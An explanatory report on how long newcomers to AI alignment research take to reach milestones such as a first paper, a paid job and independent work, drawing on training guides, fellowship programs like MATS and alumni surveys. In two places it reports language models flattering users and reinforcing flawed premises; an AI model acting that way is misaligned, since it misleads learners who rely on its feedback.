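# How long new alignment researchers take to work independently

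## What counts as independent alignment work, and how people enter the field

AI alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and on catching and containing them when they don't. Much of it is experimental. Researchers look inside neural networks for the causes of a behavior (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations), or check whether safeguards would stop a model that tried to get around them (AI control). The rest is mathematical and conceptual, and often deals with systems that don't exist yet. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025, so most of them joined recently.

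New alignment researchers need time before they can do useful work under supervision, and more time before they can work independently. How long this takes affects how fast the field can grow and whether someone who starts today can help before the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Estimates vary a great deal, partly because they often concern different questions, such as how long different people need to prepare for different jobs. For example, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says that readers might be able to apply for roles right away, but also that they might first need several years to build their skills.

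### Where the clock starts and stops

The training lag is the time between when someone starts preparing seriously for alignment research and when they reach a stated milestone. Both points are hard to define precisely.

One could count preparation from a first course, which many people take in the evenings, from the first month of full-time study, or from the opening day of a fellowship. A fellowship is a selective program of about three months in which newcomers do research under an experienced mentor, and even its opening day can be ambiguous. For example, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, mentors fellows at MATS, a large AI safety fellowship. For his group, MATS (2025) scheduled about 32 people to start a five-week online trial on February 2, 2026, and about eight of them to start the main research phase on June 1. A fellow in that group could reasonably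 give either date as the start, though they are four months apart.

The training people had before the fellowship is a bigger problem. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a report for MATS, yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) wrote that people usually need years to develop the skills for a meaningful contribution. The program's research phase lasted ten weeks at the time, so MATS preferred applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there". Measuring from the start of the fellowship therefore misses most of the training. Measuring from the first alignment course also misses a good deal, because a physicist, for example, may have learned to run a research project during a doctorate, long before thinking about AI. Lags for people with different backgrounds are not comparable unless those backgrounds are reported too.

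As for where the clock stops, five milestones cover most of what people have in mind.

1. First useful contribution: the newcomer completes work that a project needed, on a project whose direction someone else sets. From here on the newcomer is a contributor.
2. First published result: research appears in public under the newcomer's name.
3. First paid research job: an employer hires the newcomer to do alignment research. A fellowship stipend does not count.
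4. Independent project: the researcher chooses, runs and finishes a worthwhile project without close supervision. Someone who can do this is an independent researcher, with or without an employer. Self-employment alone does not qualify.
5. Leading others: the researcher sets the direction of projects and is responsible for other people's work on them. This is a research lead.

People usually reach the milestones in this order, but not always. A company may hire a good engineer who has published nothing. The milestones are also loosely defined, especially "published". Participants in BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* put out a blog post after 25 hours of work. When Anthropic announced its fellowship, it planned six months of full-time research and wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. Those fellows received funding but were not Anthropic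 employees, so they could reach the second milestone well before the third.

Independence is the hardest of the five to observe. MATS describes each fellow's work as an independent research project, but mentors on its *Autumn 2026* program page describe giving fellows very different amounts of control. One group of mentors assigns the project's direction and leaves the tactics to the fellow, while another mentor gives fellows wide latitude to scope their own projects. Two fellows could leave with similar papers after quite different amounts of practice at choosing what to work on. John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, heard that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

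New researchers usually lack research taste, the ability to tell which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing. An older guide, Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), distinguishes the roles in much the same way. Leads add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and contributors by executing projects quickly. Rogers-Smith adds, following the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, that nobody can fully separate the two activities. Contributors make small choices of direction every day, which is presumably how many of them become leads.

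How long a new researcher takes to become independent depends on the definitions used, as a hypothetical career shows. Marta, a software engineer, starts an evening course in month 0. In month 3 she posts a small replication of someone else's experiment on her blog. She quits her job in month 9 to study full time and begins a fellowship in month 12. By month 14 her mentor relies on her experiments. Their paper comes out in month 18, and a nonprofit hires her in month 22. In month 40 she finishes the first project she chose and ran herself, and in month 58 she starts leading a small team.

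| Milestone | Months since first course | Months since full-time start | Months since fellowship start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First useful contribution | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| First published result (the paper) | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| First paid research job | 22 | 13 | 10 |
| Independent project | 40 | 31 | 28 |
| Leading others | 58 | 49 | 46 |

Marta's training took either two months or almost five years, depending on how it is measured. If the blog post counts as her first published result, the lag before that result drops from 18 months to 3, or to minus 9 months when measured from the fellowship.

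### The usual route

Marta follows a path that many newcomers take at least in part: an introductory course, a technical bootcamp, a fellowship, a fellowship extension, and a job.

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course teaches participants the field's main problems and techniques. It takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks, and consists of reading, writing and online discussion in groups of about eight. BlueDot strongly recommends first taking its broader *AGI Strategy* course, which takes another 25 hours. Both courses are free. Neither teaches participants to do research, and BlueDot does not claim that they do.

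Bootcamps teach the engineering side of alignment research. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, brings about 30 people to London for four or five weeks. They must already code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. In the autumn 2026 round, after an optional week on neural-network basics, participants built and trained a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) and studied its internals. They then spent a week on reinforcement learning, a week on evaluations, and a final week on a small project, often a replication of a published paper. People with jobs can cover the same curriculum through TARA, a 14-week part-time program in the Asia-Pacific region that meets on Saturdays. Graduates of either program can build and run experiments but have had very little practice deciding which ones to run.

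The MATS fellowship began as a part-time project run by Stanford students and is now run by a nonprofit with programs in Berkeley and London. According to MATS (2026), it supported over 500 researchers and more than 100 mentors between late 2021 and January 2026. The main program is full time and normally lasts 12 weeks, though the autumn 2026 round lasted 10. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who keeps the project on course but doesn't necessarily set its scientific direction. Fellows write a research plan and present their results at a closing symposium. They learn to scope a question, abandon a bad idea, and judge what good progress looks like when no one has set an assignment.

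MATS accepts about 4 to 7 percent of applicants. It lists seven tracks, including policy, biosecurity and founding new organizations, so figures for "MATS alumni" as a whole include people who are not alignment researchers. Other fellowships have a similar format. LASR Labs runs for 13 weeks in London, and Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months, down from the original six, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing.

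After the three-month main program, MATS fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months of funded research, and about three quarters continue. MATS expects them to work with high autonomy by then. It calculates that the extension makes up around 60 percent of all the time fellows spend in the program. An alumnus of this three-month fellowship may therefore have had 15 months of paid, mentored research.

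The next step is a job, most often as a contributor at an AI company, a nonprofit or a university. New researchers have to learn some skills on the job. Teichman's interviewees wanted people who could navigate a large production codebase and coordinate across teams, and a short project with one mentor offers little chance to learn either.

Taken back to back, a six-week course, a five-week bootcamp, a 12-week fellowship and the extension last between 11 and 17 months. In practice the process takes longer because people have to wait between programs. According to MATS's announced dates, applications for its winter 2027 round closed on September 6, 2026, for a start on January 19. MATS routinely admits people who have applied several times, and since it now runs three fellowships a year, each rejection adds roughly four months. It is debatable whether the training lag should include this waiting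 time, since it delays research but doesn't reflect how fast people learn.

Many people skip steps. MATS does not require experience in AI safety, although its ideal applicant knows the field about as well as a BlueDot graduate and has done technical research, generally at postgraduate level. 80,000 Hours advises strong software engineers to apply immediately for contributor roles in experimental work, and has seen exceptional people move over from other quantitative fields in less than a year. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda tells readers to spend at most a month on the basics and then learn by doing small projects. A doctorate is an older and much slower route. In 2022, Rogers-Smith called it the default path to becoming a research lead, but noted that some engineers moved into the role gradually without one.

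### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Different kinds of researcher probably take different amounts of time to become independent, even when that time is measured the same way. From 31 interviews with senior people in the field, yams and colleagues distinguished three types. Connectors start new research agendas, linking theory to experiment. Iterators advance existing agendas through many quick experiments. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work as managers and communicators who make other people more productive. The types are loose, since experienced researchers tend to acquire the strengths of more than one, and an Iterator with enough practice can often fill a Connector's role.

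Connectors should take longest to become useful. They have to learn many competing theories of how advanced AI might behave and go wrong, then test their own ideas by arguing with experts who have little time. They produce few results along the way. Promising Connectors are also hard to identify. To judge them, the interviewees mostly trusted extended conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. A Connector's first useful contribution may be nearly the same event as their first independent project, since the contribution is a new research direction.

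An Iterator can help much sooner because there is a backlog of experiments to run and most Iterators have already proved themselves as engineers or scientists elsewhere. Still, yams and colleagues estimate that an Iterator hired from outside the field can need six months or more of extra training. Those months start after someone has become a strong engineer. They also say that a meaningful contribution usually takes years, which presumably includes the time spent becoming one. The later milestones are less certain. Iterators build research taste by running experiments and following the field's debates, but some do so slowly and some never lead a team.

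Organizations often hire Amplifiers who have little background in AI safety, because people learn to manage in almost any line of work. Amplifiers may therefore find a first job in the field almost immediately. That time shouldn't be averaged with the times for other types, because the job may not involve research, and a good research manager may never run an independent project or want to. Any figure for "new alignment researchers" that combines the types will also depend on the proportion of each, which may change because employers' preferences among the types are already changing.

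### Surveys, interviews and career histories

Surveys are one of the three main forms of evidence on training lags. A survey can count how many people reached a milestone by a certain date, but only the milestone its designers chose. TARA, for example, counts graduates who found "a fellowship or AI safety role" within a year of graduation, which combines further training and paid jobs in one category. It could track only 15 people. Surveys also tend to miss people who left the field, which makes the lag look shorter.

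Interviews with employers and mentors are useful for learning why people get stuck and what experienced researchers mean by "independent", but poor for measuring how many months people take to become independent. Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and hiring managers see only the people who apply.

A career history lists events in order, with dates, so it can separate milestones that a survey combines. But it covers only one person, usually one who did well. When 80,000 Hours asked Nanda how he had accomplished so much so early, he said it was mostly luck. He had entered interpretability when it was exciting but tiny, and a newcomer to a small, fast-growing field can very quickly become one of its most experienced people.

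## Time estimates in training guides and individual career histories

Training guides give the most detailed estimates of the first part of the lag, because a guide has to set out what readers should do each week. The most specific recent one is Neel Nanda's guide to interpretability research, which he last updated in September 2025. He calls it highly opinionated, and its time estimates are his recommendations rather than records of how long his readers took.

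### Nanda's schedule

The schedule has three stages and assumes that learners already know basic Python and introductory machine learning.

The first stage lasts at most one month of full-time work, or about 200 hours. Learners build a small transformer from scratch, practice a handful of standard techniques and read some papers. In one exercise they record a small language model's internal activity on 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, and subtract the average for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones. They add the difference to the model's activity as it writes and check whether its answers become more cheerful. Nanda caps this stage because people with academic habits often read papers for months before they write any code. He wants them to move on before they feel ready and fill the gaps later.

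The second stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, enough time for two to twenty projects. Learners needn't find an original question or publish anything. If they have learned nothing in two hours, they should try another approach. After each project, they should spend at least an hour working out what they would do differently.

In the third stage, learners take on more ambitious projects in sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint they decide whether to continue, and Nanda's default is to drop the project unless it looks truly promising. They also start choosing their questions more carefully, checking whether someone has already answered them, and writing up results for others. This stage has no end date. A good project may run for many sprints and become a paper, but Nanda expects projects to fail often.

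The first two stages take six to eight weeks of full-time work, and the first sprint brings the total to between seven and ten weeks. Someone working ten hours a week would need seven to nine months to reach the third stage.

By the end of that first sprint, a learner could have published a first result, if a blog post counts. The schedule has no date for a first useful contribution, a paid job or an independent project. Nanda writes that his curriculum gets people started on "independent research", by which he means research they do on their own. Ten weeks of short projects can't show that someone is an independent researcher in the strict sense. He also writes that this much engineering skill is often enough for an academic lab, while most companies require much more, including skill with large codebases, which takes much longer to learn.

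People with a mentor can publish serious work quickly. Nanda reports that his MATS fellows, even those completely new to interpretability, often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. But he told 80,000 Hours that he tries to select people who can already work fairly autonomously, so these fellows are unusual.

### Why research taste comes last

In an interview, Nanda ordered research skills by how soon learners get feedback on them and gave rough times for several.

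| Skill | Time until the learner finds out |
|---|---|
| Writing code that works | Minutes to hours |
| Understanding a concept | Hours |
| Designing an experiment | Days to weeks |
| Choosing a direction within a project | Weeks, maybe months |
| Choosing a project | Months |

The last three rows all cover parts of research taste. Nanda compares a learner to a neural network, which needs to train on many good examples before it predicts well. Programmers may find out dozens of times a day that their code doesn't work, but someone whose projects take three months gets feedback on their choice of project only about four times a year. That feedback is also hard to interpret, since a bug can make a good idea fail.

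Nanda therefore tells beginners not to worry about taste. He advises them to learn the fast skills first, which will make taste easier to learn later, and meanwhile to get their problems from a mentor or slightly extend a published paper. Beginners also misjudge how much taste they have. In Nanda's experience, they often become confident in a research direction well before they learn to doubt the bad ones. He thinks chasing a doomed idea once or twice can be useful.

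*How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) divides research into four phases: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up the results. Researchers need taste in all four, not only in choosing a problem. While exploring, for example, they have to judge which odd result deserves a closer look, and later they have to design an experiment that separates two plausible explanations. A fellow whose mentor supplies the problem can still practice most of this every week.

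A mentor speeds up the process by predicting today what the learner would otherwise discover in three months. Nanda calls this "supervised data", after the labeled examples that machine-learning models train on. When the learner proposes an experiment and the mentor explains why it probably won't work, the learner gains an example without spending weeks on the experiment. Nanda recommends that learners repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask for corrections.

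Mentoring takes surprisingly little time. Nanda takes on about eight MATS fellows roughly every six months, puts them in pairs, and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. He often doesn't read their code. He mostly helps by judging what they should do next, which takes him little effort but would be hard for them. He considers pressing people to abandon a failing project one of the most valuable things he does.

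A mentor's judgment clearly helps a project go faster, but it's less clear how much sooner the fellow becomes independent. A fellow can rely on a mentor's taste for three months and publish a good paper while making few of the important choices. Nanda believes that people also learn taste much faster with a mentor, and his explanation is plausible, but his evidence is his own impression of people he selected and trained. He also warns that many mentors have poor taste. Quick feedback from those mentors would teach fellows the wrong things.

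### Estimates by starting background

Nanda's schedule suits people who can already program. A 2022 self-study guide for future research engineers starts much earlier. It has seven levels, from the basic arguments about AI risk through programming, machine learning and transformers to original experiments. Each level takes at least 100 to 200 hours, or 700 to 1,400 in total. The author calculates that this takes 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week. At 40 hours a week, it would take roughly four to eight months.

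The author considers people employable after the sixth level, when they can read a recent paper and efficiently reproduce its main technique. Reaching that point takes an estimated 600 to 1,200 hours, not counting the time it takes to find a job. The author was still hoping to become a research engineer and based these rough guesses on other guides and conversations with people in the field.

80,000 Hours describes what employers want to see from software engineers, which is more useful than a number of months. A Google DeepMind team said it would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to talk immediately to anyone who could add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library with a few weeks' work. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Charlie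 Rogers-Smith adds that the Anthropic test describes people the company would expect to contribute in their first week, and stresses that it doesn't show who could become such a person.

The estimates are much longer for people who want to lead research. According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of research leads have a PhD, which takes four to six years. Applicants to a top machine-learning program usually need publications first, and may have to spend a year or two as a research assistant to get them. A new graduate with no publications might therefore take five to eight years to finish a doctorate. British and EU doctorates can be quicker, at about three to four years according to gabem's *ML safety research advice*, though students may need a master's degree first.

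| Starting point | Estimate | What the person can do by then | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no programming | 600–1,200 hours | Apply for research engineering jobs | Seven-level guide, 2022 |
| Basic Python and machine learning | 6–8 weeks full time | Start longer projects alone | Nanda's guide, 2025 |
| Strong software engineering | No extra time | Apply for contributor jobs | 80,000 Hours |
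| Exceptional talent in another quantitative field | Sometimes under a year | Move into AI safety | 80,000 Hours |
| New graduate without publications | 5–8 years | Finish a PhD, the usual preparation for research leads | Sum of two estimates by 80,000 Hours |

The rows differ so much mainly because they start and stop at different points. The five to eight years in the last row are the time to a credential, and students publish long before they graduate. A doctoral student could reach the first two milestones, and perhaps the fourth, well before the end. 80,000 Hours also argues that a PhD shouldn't count as pure delay, since students can do useful research and people in any career spend their first couple of years learning.

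Nanda goes further and says that nobody needs to finish a PhD. He sees it as a place to learn, and thinks students should leave when they get a research job that would teach them more. He persuaded Josh Engels, an interpretability researcher, to drop out a few years early and join his team. Nanda has no doctorate and admits that he is biased. He does accept one argument for the PhD, that students often have more freedom to develop their own research agendas than they would at many companies. This freedom matters most for Connectors, who start new agendas.

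People could lead research without a doctorate even in 2022. In a passage that Rogers-Smith adapted from Rohin Shah, the writer could name ten people without a doctorate who were doing a research lead's work and clearly deserved funding. Rogers-Smith also suggests that people can test themselves without enrolling, by doing six to twelve months of full-time machine-learning research and seeing whether they publish at the level good programs expect.

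The guides say less about people who already have a PhD in machine learning or another science. Nanda expects experienced researchers from other fields to relearn some of their instincts. He still wants them to do the short projects but hopes they will learn faster.

The time needed to get into theoretical work is harder to estimate. Rogers-Smith says he doesn't really know how people do it. He suggests they spend about 50 hours reading on one topic and another 50 trying to say something new about it, mainly to find out whether they enjoy it. In 2022, he thought that getting fully up to date on alignment took months of full-time study, but that people could learn the most important parts much faster.

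Most of these figures are old. The 80,000 Hours career review is still the organization's current advice, but it had already published nearly the same estimates when METR, an evaluations organization, was still called ARC Evals. The hiring tests are dated too. In 2022, Rogers-Smith quoted a staff member at the nonprofit Redwood Research who said that anyone able to program a transformer should probably be talking to Redwood. In 2025, Nanda made programming a transformer an exercise for the first month. Learners can probably pick up the basics in fewer hours than the 2022 guides suggest, but the basics probably impress employers less than they did then.

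### How AI tools help learners

Language models are one reason the basics have become easier. In July 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that anyone entering a field without using them was making a mistake. He said the models could already do many things about as well as a junior person, which made them very useful to someone below that level. He thought they were still quite bad at expert work, though models have improved a great deal since then.

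Nanda thinks most people use language models too passively. A learner who asks for a summary of a paper can't easily tell whether they have understood it. He suggests that learners give the model the paper, explain it in their own words, and ask what they got wrong. They can also ask for exercises. Because models tend to flatter their users, he recommends pretending that someone else wrote the explanation, ideally someone who enjoys harsh criticism.

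He advises people who are learning to program from a tutorial to write the code themselves and use the model only as a tutor. He says people who just need a result can let a coding agent write the program. In one day, one of his fellows built a working AI agent that looks for differences between two versions of a model.

Nanda's best evidence that these tools shorten training comes from his own fellows. When he wrote the guide, he had been struck by how much better the fellows from six months earlier were than those from twelve months earlier, and he credited better language models with a good chunk of the improvement. He may well be right, but the later fellows might have been stronger applicants, or Nanda might have become a better mentor.

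The tools should help most with skills that already have fast feedback, such as coding and understanding papers. If so, developing research taste will take up a larger share of the time needed to become independent. But faster coding also shortens projects, and someone who finishes a project in three weeks instead of three months gets four times as many chances to learn which projects were worth doing. How much sooner the tools make researchers independent depends on how much of a project is spent programming. Nanda says that people often spend more than half of an interpretability project working out which questions to ask.

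### A first paper in eight months

In 2026 an independent researcher described getting a first AI security paper accepted at a workshop, part of a conference on cryptography and network security, after eight months of work with one collaborator. The researcher spent two weeks checking that the idea was possible, four months building the system and collecting results, and four months writing the paper and making what the researcher called strategic mistakes.

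This is a fairly clean measure of how long one project took, but the training took longer. The researcher had already been through BlueDot, given up on other projects when they became difficult, and had an economics paper rejected. The eight months may also have led to more than a first publication, since the two collaborators chose the project and finished it with only strategic advice from people in other fields. Whether the project was independent in the strict sense depends on how worthwhile the work was, and workshops accept papers that conferences wouldn't.

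The researcher gave the economics paper a 65 percent chance of success and the security paper a 70 percent chance of failure. The economics paper failed and the security paper succeeded. Two forecasts prove very little, but testing them took two whole papers, which shows how slowly people learn research taste.

The researcher disagrees with Nanda's advice to drop a project after each sprint unless it looks truly promising. Dropping projects had been this researcher's problem, and progress came only from staying with one question after the first ideas had failed, because the failures showed why the question was hard. The researcher also thinks Nanda says too little about working with other people. The researcher estimates that an invested collaborator can provide around 80 percent of the calibration that a mentor would, and adds that peer reviewers provide free technical criticism. Language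 models were a poor substitute because they reinforced flawed premises and wasted a lot of time.

In eight months, a learner who follows Nanda could complete 16 or more sprints and get a lot of practice choosing questions. But someone who abandoned every project would never learn to carry one through to a paper, and the writing alone took this researcher four months. Nanda tells people to continue when a project is going well, so the disagreement is mostly about what to do when one is going badly. The right approach probably depends on the person. Nanda warned in his interview that people tend to hear advice as a reason to do more of what they already overdo. His rule is needed by a perfectionist who has spent a year on one hopeless idea, but someone who has dropped ten projects in a row needs to stick with one.

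### From newcomer to team lead

Nanda's career is the best-known example of a fast rise. He first read about AI safety at about 14 and, by his own account, did nothing about it for a long time. After finishing his undergraduate degree during the pandemic, he took a gap year and did three internships at AI safety labs, none of which he much enjoyed. Anthropic then hired him as roughly the fourth member of its interpretability team, which had grown to more than 25 people by 2025.

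In 2023, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* introduced Nanda as a researcher at Google DeepMind. He had joined expecting to do his own research, but the team's lead stepped down a few months later and Nanda took over. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, said he had no management experience. Nanda therefore became a research lead within about four years of starting his gap year, and about a decade after he first read about the subject.

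Nanda's speed depended on a sudden vacancy and on how small the field was when he entered it, neither of which a newcomer can plan. Someone who learns just as fast today has many more experienced researchers ahead of them. Nanda argues that people can still improve their odds by meeting others in the field and accepting opportunities that seem frightening but have little downside. He also thinks today's courses and fellowships make the field much easier to enter than it was for him.

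Arthur Conmy, one of his former MATS fellows, has had a similar rise. By July 2025, Conmy was running an applied interpretability team at Google DeepMind. MATS began in late 2021, so he went from fellow to research lead in less than four years. He was also relatively early to the field.

People may be able to mentor others much sooner than they can lead a team. Nanda advises newcomers to ask junior researchers for help, because they have more time, and thinks that someone who joined his team in the past six months could often be a good mentor. However, that person may have begun training years before Google DeepMind hired them.

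### Experienced professionals

For mid-career professionals, learning may take less time than getting hired. In interviews published in 2026, 18 professionals from fields such as technology, law, policy and healthcare described trying to move into AI safety. Thirteen, with an average of 15 years of experience, called it the most complicated career change they had made. Most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses, fellowships and conferences.

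One senior professional went through an eight-stage, eight-month hiring process for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totaling eight hours, several interviews with the organization's leaders and a work trial. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know about the earlier submissions. One organization received 670 applications for a single position in special projects.

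These accounts provide little evidence about how long it takes to learn research, because many of the roles were in areas like operations, communications and product management. They show that even people with decades of management experience can wait a long time for a first job in AI safety. Employers partly looked for signs that someone already belonged to the AI safety community, such as attending its events or programs, and outsiders need time to acquire those.

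Seven of the professionals eventually felt unable to keep trying. Five worked on their own projects, and some people registered organizations or started consultancies. A survey might list such people as independent, but they had started working for themselves because the usual routes into the field hadn't worked for them.

### Survivorship bias

These career histories are subject to survivorship bias, because people who succeed are more likely to write about their careers and interviewers are more likely to invite them. The average of these histories is therefore not a reliable estimate of the usual training lag.

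Suppose that 100 people start training. Ten publish a paper after eight months, 20 publish after 30 months, and 70 give up without publishing. The average time to publication is about 23 months among those who publish, and only eight months among the fastest ten, who are the most likely to appear on a podcast. Both averages exclude most of the group, because most people in it never publish.

The eight-month paper's author reports that, of roughly a dozen friends who had gone through BlueDot, very few had since published peer-reviewed technical work on AI safety. Many had applied to competitive fellowships such as MATS, and none had got in. A circle of friends isn't a random sample either, but it is a reminder that a list of success stories can leave out many people.

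The interviews with experienced professionals may be biased in the other direction. Most participants volunteered after the interviewers published an earlier article on how the field finds and hires people. Someone who had found a job easily would have had less reason to respond.

Conmy's career shows that a fellow can be running a team at a major AI company within four years. Finding out how often that happens would require following everyone who started when he did, including those who left.

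## What alumni surveys show

Surveys of fellowship alumni include people whose careers are too ordinary to get an article, so they give a better idea than career histories of how many newcomers reach each milestone. MATS has published the most data, while other programs tend to give one or two figures in their advertisements. Nearly all of these figures measure time from the fellowship and leave out earlier training.

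### The 2024 MATS survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS asked the alumni of its first four programs what they had done since. Seventy-two of them (46 percent) replied. The first program ran in the winter of 2021–22 and the fourth in the summer of 2023, so the time alumni had had to establish themselves ranged from about half a year to more than two years.

Of those who replied, 49 percent were working or interning on alignment or AI control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Only one person was working or interning on making AI more capable. During or since the program, 68 percent had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

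"Working or interning" includes interns who may still be learning the basics of the job. The answers about hiring give only a rough idea of how many respondents had found jobs. About 39 of the 72 had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64 percent of those who gave details had accepted an offer. If the rest of the 39 did equally well, about 25 respondents, roughly a third, had found a job this way. Others may have gone straight to work with a mentor or started an organization.

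More than half of the alumni didn't reply. If the 72 who did were 46 percent of the total, there were about 156 alumni, 84 of whom didn't reply. The two alignment categories together contain 56 people. The true share in alignment could therefore be anywhere from 36 percent (56 of 156), if all 84 had left the field, to 90 percent (140 of 156), if all 84 had stayed. The same calculation works for the other answers.

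| Outcome | Among the 72 who replied | If none of the other 84 did this | If all of the other 84 did this |
|---|---|---|---|
| In alignment, either way | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Working or interning on alignment | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| Researching alignment independently | 29% | 13% | 67% |
| Published alignment research | 68% | 31% | 85% |

Neither extreme is likely. The true share of alumni in alignment was probably below 78 percent, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it, though busy researchers ignore surveys too. If alumni who did not respond were half as likely to be in alignment as those who did, the share was 57 percent.

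MATS later gave a similar figure for a much larger group. When it advertised its summer 2026 program, it wrote that about 80 percent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10 percent had co-founded AI safety startups. It didn't explain how it had counted. After the 2024 survey, MATS staff said they were looking up where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information. If the 80 percent comes from that work, non-response should affect it much less than it affects a survey result. But "AI safety or security" is broader than alignment research and would include, for example, policy analysts.

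### A year after starting MATS

MATS followed a smaller group more closely. Fifty fellows from its winter 2023–24 program applied for a four-month extension, which required their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and funding from an outside grantmaker. MATS accepted 36. About five months after the extension ended in July 2024, MATS collected surveys and interviews from 18 of them. This was roughly a year after they began the main program.

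Eleven of the 18 (61 percent) were working full time on AI safety, four more were doing some related work, and three were unemployed. Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were PhD students, so few of the 11 can have had ordinary jobs. MATS gives both 6 percent and about 17 percent as the share at established safety organizations, which would be one person or three. Most of the group had moved into full-time safety work within a year, but only a few had reached the third milestone, a paid research job with an employer.

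Because some fellows did not respond, the share of all 36 working full time on AI safety could have been anywhere from 31 to 81 percent.

Most of these fellows wanted to join a frontier AI company. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to do this and succeeded, though one took a non-safety technical job at such a company. In an earlier survey of 16 fellows, at least 60 percent worried about their technical readiness, including top companies' demands for three to five years of engineering experience, which no fellowship can supply.

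The extension also shows why a three-month program often isn't long enough for a first paper. Fellows generally felt that they had only just built momentum during the ten-week main program and were far from publishable results. By the end of the extension, about three quarters had published a paper, blog post or codebase. MATS reports the peer-reviewed share inconsistently, as either 57 percent of all fellows or 57 percent of those who published, which would be about 43 percent of all fellows.

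### How long a first publication takes

MATS's survey from the third quarter of 2025 covers more programs, so it allows a rough estimate of how publication rates rise with time. The unsigned analysis of the results is one of 31 that MATS (2026) produced in May 2026 from its internal application records and mentor evaluations to help design its autumn selection process.

Of the 123 respondents, the analysis covers the 106 whose latest program was summer 2023 or later. Alumni chose whether to take part, and MATS warns that the respondents are heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni and recommends treating the results as an upper bound.

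The employment figures, unlike the publication figures, contradict each other, so they are unusable. Among the 18 people who continued into the extension after the summer 2025 program, 94 percent supposedly worked at an AI safety organization and 100 percent at a frontier AI company. In the written summary, 50 to 80 percent or more of all respondents worked at safety organizations.

MATS also keeps a record of alumni publications, which it used in *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* This record doesn't depend on who answers a survey, so it is a useful check on the survey results. The table below combines main programs with their extensions. The times are approximate and assume that programs began in January and June, as the winter and summer rounds do now.

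| Latest program | Published, 2025 survey | Time since start | Published, May 2026 record | Time since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 | 17 of 20 (85%) | 20–26 months | 33 of 51 (65%), winter only | 28 months |
| Summer 2024 | 17 of 23 (74%) | 14 months | 57 of 75 (76%) | 23 months |
| Winter 2024–25 | 22 of 30 (73%) | 8 months | 56 of 73 (77%) | 16 months |
| Summer 2025 | 12 of 33 (36%) | 2 months | 57 of 96 (59%) | 11 months |
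| Winter 2025–26 | — | — | 12 of 87 (14%) | 4 months |

Both sets of figures rise steeply in the first year and then level off. The share of fellows with a recorded publication passes one half somewhere between 4 and 11 months after the start. A typical MATS fellow therefore seems to publish something within a year of starting, but a quarter to a third have no recorded publication after about two years.

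This compares different groups at one moment, and the groups may differ in other ways. The winter 2023–24 fellows had the most time to publish of anyone in the record, yet a smaller share of them had published than of the fellows from the next two programs. Perhaps later fellows were stronger, or AI tools helped them finish sooner, or MATS tracked them more carefully. The samples are also tiny. The jump from 36 to 73 percent is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among 73, 74 and 85 percent could easily be noise.

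The bias that MATS warns about is visible in at least one cohort. All ten survey respondents from the winter 2023–24 program and its extension had published, but the record, compiled months later, lists publications for only 65 percent of that cohort. Alumni who had published were probably more willing to reply. Some may also have counted blog posts, which the record leaves out because it tracks papers and citations. For summer 2024, the survey and the record nearly agree.

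Respondents also seem to have read the question loosely. It was about publications after MATS, but many people from the summer 2025 program were still in it or had just finished when the survey went out. Even so, six of the 33 reported a paper at a top conference, presumably counting work from during or before the program.

Papers at top conferences take longer. The share of survey respondents with one was 18 percent for the summer 2025 program, 30 percent for winter 2024–25, 43 percent for summer 2024 and 50 percent for the two older programs combined. If a first publication means a top conference paper, the typical lag would therefore be around two years, though the typical fellow may never publish one.

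### Results from other programs

Anthropic's fellows get jobs unusually quickly. In autumn 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 200 people had taken part in its four-month program since early 2025. Over 65 percent of fellows had published work from the program, and over 35 percent of those in past cohorts had joined the company full time. Nobody else reports so many people moving into a paid research job at one employer. But Anthropic chooses the fellows itself and can watch them work for four months before deciding whom to hire.

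The figures used to be higher. In a posting with a January 2026 application deadline, Anthropic wrote that over 80 percent of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40 percent had received a full-time offer. The program may have become less selective as it grew, but the measures also changed, and some people produce a paper without publishing it or turn down an offer. Some recent fellows were probably also still writing their papers.

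According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page, over 80 percent of the program's first cohort now work full time in AI safety. LASR Labs reports that 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Neither says how many people it counted or how long after the program it counted them. Both figures include more than alignment researchers, because Astra has a strategy and governance stream and LASR Labs lists the EU AI Act office and a grantmaker among its alumni's employers.

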